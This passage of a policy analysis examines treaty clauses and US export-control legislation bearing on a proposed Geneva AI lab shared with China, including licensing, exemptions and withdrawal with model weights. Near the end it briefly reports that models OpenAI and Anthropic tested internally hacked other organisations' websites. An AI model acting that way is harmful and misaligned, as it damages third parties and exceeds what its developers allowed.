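The founders could write: *Members shall transfer what the lab needs, except where their national laws forbid it.* The space station agreement works this way. So does the memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency in JAXA's *Article 6*, which commits the two agencies to handling requests "expeditiously" but sets no deadline.

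Under this clause, suppliers would still need a licence before Chinese institutions could use 2,000 H100s. If BIS refused, China would lose its promised 10% of the computing time, and the United States would not have broken the treaty. The founders could limit China's loss by reducing its payments whenever a refusal reduced its share.

The clause is easy to adopt because no member has to change its export laws. It would still help settle who pays, who may apply for licences and how the lab marks controlled documents.

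### A clause that sets a deadline for licences

A stronger clause would read: *Members shall decide every licence application for the lab within 30 days and give written reasons for any refusal.* Congress set similar limits in the AUKUS law, which allows 30 days for applications connected with government-to-government agreements and 45 for others. The State Department says it is meeting those limits.

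BIS's normal limit for reviewing a licence application is 90 days. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and every batch of spares needed a new licence, about 250 would fail during a 90-day review and about 80 during a 30-day one.

However, officials can meet a deadline by refusing an application. A company commenting on the AUKUS rule feared that they would do this when time was running out, although the State Department replied that it had no such policy. The founders could treat silence as approval, but that would give a cautious official a reason to refuse just before the deadline. If officials had to explain refusals in writing, the lab could at least correct its application and try again.

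### A binding exemption for listed items, sites and people

The treaty could remove the need for most licences with this clause: *No member shall require a licence for a listed item sent to a listed site for use by a listed person.* The lists might cover accelerators, servers and repair manuals; the machine halls in Geneva; the permanent staff; and named research institutions in each country.

Chinese institutions on the list could then use 2,000 H100s remotely from Shanghai without an end-use licence. The Chinese engineer looking for a hardware fault in Geneva could read the confidential chip documents, including any on the processor core. If the engineer took the documents to Shanghai, the exemption would no longer apply, because Shanghai is not a listed site. Ordinary export law would still apply to any institute not on the list.

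The clause should exclude anything controlled under the ITAR. Including arms would trigger the comparability test and the Tiananmen sanctions, and the lab has little need for weapons data.

The main difficulty would be keeping the lists up to date. If Congress required a new law for every substantive change, as the Senate committee wanted for the British and Australian arrangements, the lab might need one for each generation of chips. The treaty should therefore define chips by their control-list entry and let the members add sites and people by agreement. A long exclusion list would be just as damaging, because if it excluded every chip faster than the H200, the exemption would soon cover only old hardware.

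### Suspending export and counter-sanctions laws together

The broadest clause would read: *For the lab's authorised purposes, members suspend their export controls and any law that penalises compliance with another member's controls.* The AUKUS arrangements have no equivalent of the second suspension, since none of the three countries was threatening to punish companies for obeying the others' controls.

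If BIS could not attach a condition about the Xi'an institute, the lab's council would decide whether the institute's twelve scientists could log in, and the Beijing centre would not have to choose between American and Chinese law.

Much would depend on who decides what the lab's purposes are. Suppose the United States thought the twelve scientists were doing military research and China said they were studying weather. If each member could decide for itself, the clause would be little stronger than one deferring to national law. If a majority of the council decided, France, Japan and China could together overrule the United States on the use of American chips.

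The founders could instead suspend only the counter-sanctions laws, and only for restrictions listed in an annex. The United States could keep its condition, and China would agree beforehand that the Beijing centre may comply with it. This narrower version would work well with the exemption for listed people, because the members would agree on both the permissions and the remaining restrictions.

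### The legislation each clause would need

| Clause | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to national law | None | None | None |
| Deadline for licences | A presidential order or new regulations; a statute to bind later administrations | New ministry rules, or a statute if existing law sets a longer period | None; France can set its own deadline |
| Binding exemption | An act of Congress, including penalties for misuse | Ratification by the national legislature's Standing Committee, and changes to export and data rules | An agreement made by the EU itself, or an amendment to its dual-use regulation |
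| Mutual suspension | An act of Congress that names each law it suspends | The same, and a law or decision limiting the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | The same, and a unanimous decision for any EU sanctions involved |

In the United States, even a self-executing treaty would need an accompanying statute to create a binding exemption, because prosecutors must be able to charge anyone who uses the exemption to smuggle chips.

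Chinese law requires the Standing Committee to ratify any treaty that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The constitution does not settle how treaties rank against statutes, so the other founders should also ask for matching amendments to the statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, could change its own decrees on foreign sanctions, but only the legislature can limit the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which is a statute.

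France could not grant the exemption alone. Dual-use exports are part of EU trade policy, which the EU's institutions control, so the EU would have to join the agreement or authorise France to grant the exemption. Agreements that the EU concludes rank above EU regulations. Japan would need matching changes, and so would Switzerland, because anything that leaves Geneva is a Swiss export.

### When a member leaves with the weights

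The British and Australian treaties let a party withdraw after six months' notice if it believes its national interests are in jeopardy. Six months is long enough to wind up a supply contract, but a member could copy the lab's model weights in hours.

If the treaty deferred to national law, little would change on the day China left. The United States could deny China new chips and computing time, but it could not recall weights that were already in Shanghai. If the lab had trained them in Geneva, American law might not cover them. The treaty should therefore state that limits on using and sharing the weights continue after withdrawal, as the space station's rules on marked data do.

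A licensing deadline would not affect the weights. The treaty would only have to settle what happens to unfinished applications and whether existing licences continue.

Under a binding exemption, the founders could borrow a rule from AUKUS. Defence items that a British or Australian company makes with American data received under the AUKUS exemption remain subject to American re-export rules. The lab's treaty could let a former member keep using the weights for civilian research but forbid it to pass them on. It could instead require the member to delete them, although nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

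Withdrawal from a mutual suspension would bring the old laws back into force. Without a transitional rule, the Beijing centre might be sued for closing accounts while the suspension applied, and an American supplier might face questions about chips it had lawfully delivered. The treaty should protect everything people did under the suspension, and each country should repeat that protection in its own legislation.

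The United States might itself leave the treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, though in 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO unless the Senate consents or Congress passes an act allowing it. A similar provision could protect the lab, but no court has ruled whether such a limit is constitutional. If the United States left, the weights in Geneva would stay with the other members.

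The lab could avoid most of these problems by keeping the only complete copy of the weights in Geneva and letting members work on it there. It could encrypt the copy so that no one could move it without keys from several members. But China would then give up the protection of receiving the weights as the work proceeds.

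## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept an exemption

Every form of exemption needs the US government's consent, and the stronger forms need an act of Congress. In early December 2026, however, Congress was close to passing a law that would tighten the chip controls on China.

### The chip bills in Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act sets American defence policy for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members attach bills to it that might stall on their own. This year House and Senate leaders agreed to add three bills on AI chips and needed only one more approval, from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott gave it on 3 December and that the final text could appear within days. Scott had not backed the measures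 before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Main effect | Furthest vote on the separate bill | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2 | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
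| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Approved by the same committee | As above |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | Approved by the same committee | As above |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote use of controlled items | Full House, 369–22 | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |

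A similar measure failed at this stage a year ago. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before foreign ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

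The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) matters most to the Geneva lab. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The bill requires a licence for advanced chips going to any entity that is located or headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is. The lab probably meets none of these conditions. But Faisal reports that the defence-bill version also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. That could write BIS's November rule on remote access into statute, which a later administration could not repeal by itself.

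If the final law treats Chinese remote users like Chinese buyers, several provisions of the April text would restrict the lab. BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes the B200 but not the H100. It would also have to refuse licences for data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if their TPP is 4,800 or more. The lab could share its H100s with Chinese institutions but could not replace them with a newer chip, even one that was no faster. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would last until about June 2028.

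For H100s, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the Chinese user "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. Few officials would sign that certification for a large Chinese university. The U.S. Senate text also forbids general licences, so BIS could not cover these users with one standing permission. Adding a paragraph to Licence Exception GOV would not help either, because a regulation cannot override a statute.

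The bill has its own exemption, for chips that stay under the ownership and control of a "trusted United States person". Owners from China and the other countries of concern may together hold no more than 10% of such a company. BIS would have to consider extending the exemption to allied countries. If it kept the 10% limit, the extension would not cover a lab in which China held one of four equal shares, or MacAskill's project if China bought the 23% on offer.

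Congress could also intervene in individual cases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* describes a 30-day review in which Congress may block a chip export by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. The President can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a licence would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

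The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It would not ban anything by itself. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), does not distinguish between machines in America and machines abroad. The November rule probably does not cover a scientist in Shanghai using a computer in Virginia, but the bill would let BIS require a licence for that use, so an American site would lose much of its advantage.

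In the House debate, Bill Huizenga of Michigan argued that if China cannot buy a chip, it should not be able to rent one. Michael Baumgartner of Washington listed uses to prevent, such as training "systems that evade human oversight". A safety laboratory might need to train small versions of such systems to study them. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

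### An administration that permits sales and restricts access

The White House has been friendlier to chip sales than Congress. The committee's 42–2 vote in January went against the White House's wishes, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By July the administration had still not stated a public position on the three bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks now presents AI OVERWATCH as a way to write President Trump's policy into law, which makes the bill harder for Trump to oppose.

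BIS approved large chip sales to China and then, in November, restricted the remote use of chips in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department as "rushing" to put that rule in place. The department has also restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators look into whether chips reached China unlawfully, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

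These policies are more consistent than they seem, because a licensed sale earns Washington a tariff and gives BIS a named buyer, while Chinese use of a data centre in Malaysia does neither. The lab is asking for remote access, which both the administration and Congress want to restrict, and it offers Washington no tariff. It can at least offer named users and records that BIS may inspect.

A president who proposed an exemption would face critics in both parties. When Xi Jinping visited in September, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Warren and Andy Kim to press Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). On the right, Scissors and Wong accuse Washington of "protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in their American Enterprise Institute commentary, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for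 Congress* (2026). The lab can't rely on people who campaign for stronger AI safeguards either. One of their groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed all three chip bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

### Beijing's statements and its chip purchases

Chinese leaders have said publicly that AI could escape human control. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, calls the organisation Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international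 AI supply-chain initiative.

China would already have its own institution when talks about a joint lab began, and might prefer to run joint research through it. The most widely reported theme of Xi's speech was openness, which commentators took to mean models with freely downloadable weights. A Geneva lab that published its work would suit that policy better than one that kept its models secret.

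In late August or early September, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers read as Beijing's conditions for AI talks with Washington. The first was to separate security threats from technological competition. The second was that American rules must bind American companies equally, with outside audits of firms such as Anthropic. If Beijing applied the second condition to a joint lab, it would probably accept access logs and a ban on military work only if they covered American users too. BIS has aimed its controls at China and a few other countries, so equal treatment would be new for BIS.

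Beijing regards the export controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. In July it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yet it has reportedly kept most of the US-licensed H200s out of the mainland. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

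Beijing evidently wants Chinese companies to have computing power without depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The lab would create that dependence on a small scale. Chinese officials might accept it more easily because the American chips would be in Switzerland and would not replace Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres. This is a guess about their reasoning, since they have said nothing about a joint lab.

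### The case for an exemption

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want every country in their lab eventually, because they think a lab without China would leave a rival programme running outside it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same reason in September for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The best reply is that a rival with too few chips may not matter much. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. His estimate is cited in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a statement by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. If he is right, allies could build the lab alone and stay ahead, which is close to how MacAskill's plan would begin.

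The reply is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because chips are only one way to catch up. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that does this gets some of the benefit of its rival's chips without owning them. The allied lab would probably stay ahead, but it would still face competition.

MacAskill's plan offers chips as a reward for membership, which assumes something like the claim that China will not join without real access. But China has limited American chips at home, which is a good reason to doubt that they are the reward it wants most. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from China's own laboratories. If so, Beijing might join to see how American developers test their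 systems. China would still need a real benefit from the lab, but it might accept information instead of 2,000 accelerators.

Finally, supporters have to show that Washington can supervise the access. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the location of chips. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported both statements in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

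The location of this lab's machines is easy to verify, because an inspector can walk into a hall in Geneva and count them. It is harder to find out what a user in Shanghai is computing and who will receive the results, and a location signal reveals neither.

### The case against an exemption

Opponents argue above all that computing power is America's main advantage over China. Banks says so, and FDD Action quotes Alibaba AI researcher Lin Junyang as acknowledging that American computing resources might be ten to a hundred times China's. The group also warns that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

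This argument is strong against mass sales but weak against the example lab. China's share would be 2,000 chips, about 0.2% of the number BIS has already approved for sale to China, and they would stay in Switzerland. The argument gets stronger as the lab grows. If the lab became the world's only developer of advanced AI, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, it might own a million accelerators, and China's 10% share would be 100,000. Founders who want Congress to approve a small lab should therefore not describe it as the first stage of a very large one.

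Some people think that letting China buy American chips helps Washington by keeping China dependent on American technology (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). The sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH bill want the Commerce Department to determine whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. China's new import approvals suggest that it would not.

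Opponents can also point out that shared knowledge cannot be taken back, such as the explanations of failed satellite launches that American engineers gave their Chinese counterparts. The best answer is that some knowledge is worth giving to a rival. The Center for American Progress argues that research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and on controlling models should be public, possibly even if China publishes nothing in return, because a badly controlled Chinese model would endanger Americans too. But it limits this advice to safety research and wants American labs to guard their other technology.

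The line between the two is not always clear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better commercial product, and possibly a better weapon. An exemption is easier to defend for research on detecting deception or testing for dangerous behaviour, and hardest to defend for model weights, which contain nearly all of the model's capabilities.

A third objection is that supervision tends to fail. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Supervision of the satellite programme had gaps even with American monitors at the launch site. Supporters can reply that a joint lab is a single site with known users and can close an account within seconds. After a breach, the lab would then lose the computing time and results the user had already obtained, but not the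 machines. That reply works for computing time but not for model weights, because a user needs to copy them only once.

An exemption might also encourage other countries and companies to ask for the same, but Congress has kept exceptions narrow before. It renewed NASA's permission to pay Russia for space station work several times over fifteen years without giving other agencies a general right to do so. A statute could likewise name the lab and its sites and set an end date.

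### Three requests and their chances

An exemption could cover small-model safety research, supervised computing time, or the full sharing of frontier weights. The table gives a judgement of the chance that both Washington and Beijing would approve each of these before the end of 2028, assuming that the four governments have signed a founding agreement and make the request in 2027. Such an agreement is unlikely at present, so the chances without that assumption are much lower.

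| Request | Decisions in Washington | Decisions in Beijing | Chance (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on small models | A BIS opinion, and licences for any controlled chip documents; probably no vote | Permission for Chinese staff and models to take part | About 70% |
| Supervised computing time on 2,000 H100s | A BIS licence with support from the Treasury and the National Security Council; possibly a review by Congress | Permission for the Chinese partner to enforce American conditions | About 20% |
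| Full sharing of frontier weights | The President's approval; an act of Congress if it is to bind later presidents | Permission to contribute Chinese models, if the October draft becomes law | Below 5% |

**Safety research on small models** needs very little legal relief, because Chinese institutions could stay under the remote-access limit and most research methods are not on the control list. The founders would mainly want a written assurance from BIS that both conditions will continue. If the defence bill restricts remote use without setting a minimum size, they would need an exemption that only Congress could provide. The Wolf Amendment would also require the White House science office to avoid purely bilateral work with China.

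Both governments have hinted at interest in this kind of research. Before the September talks, Washington was considering how the two countries' companies might share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, and Chinese state media had raised the idea of joint testing for capabilities that could cause serious harm. The main danger is that Beijing will see small-model research as a way to keep it out of the important work.

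**Supervised computing time** is a much harder request. BIS could approve it under the present rules without a vote in Congress. If AI OVERWATCH gives Congress a review, opponents would need a two-thirds majority to block it over a veto. In January, 94% of the House members who voted supported the Remote Access Security Act. Some of them might hesitate to block a supervised lab that France and Japan had helped found, but an administration would not want to test this often.

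The timing is also bad. A lab with H100s could apply at once, but one that wanted Blackwell chips might have to wait until mid-2028, a few months before a US presidential election. Few candidates would want to defend a licence giving China computing time then.

**Full sharing of frontier weights** is the least likely to be accepted, even though American law currently controls weights less than it controls chips. In June the administration cut allies off from Anthropic's models, which they could use only over a network, so it would be very unlikely to let China copy a better one. The Center for American Progress also describes what is effectively a secret licensing system for American frontier models, which gives the government another way to object. Beijing has doubts too, since its October draft would restrict the export of "important" large models.

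### Events that could change the odds

The text of the defence bill will come first. If negotiators drop the remote-access wording, as they dropped the GAIN AI Act, BIS will still be free to license the lab case by case. If the wording stays, the founders will want to know whether it has a size threshold and whether it lets BIS make exceptions for a body that the United States helped found.

A serious AI accident could make both governments more willing to cooperate. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' websites, and the Center for American Progress thinks the shock helped bring Washington and Beijing closer to talks. An accident that crossed a border would probably do more. But if investigators traced an attack to Chinese users of licensed American chips, the second and third requests would have almost no chance for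 years.

If Chinese chips improved, China could get more of its computing time outside the lab. Washington would then give up less by sharing computing time, but Beijing would have less need of the lab.

The founders can at least choose the order of their requests. If Chinese and American researchers work on small models for two years without a breach, BIS will have access logs to examine when the lab asks for more computing time. If the founders ask for everything at once, opponents can cite the danger of sharing weights to defeat the safety research as well.
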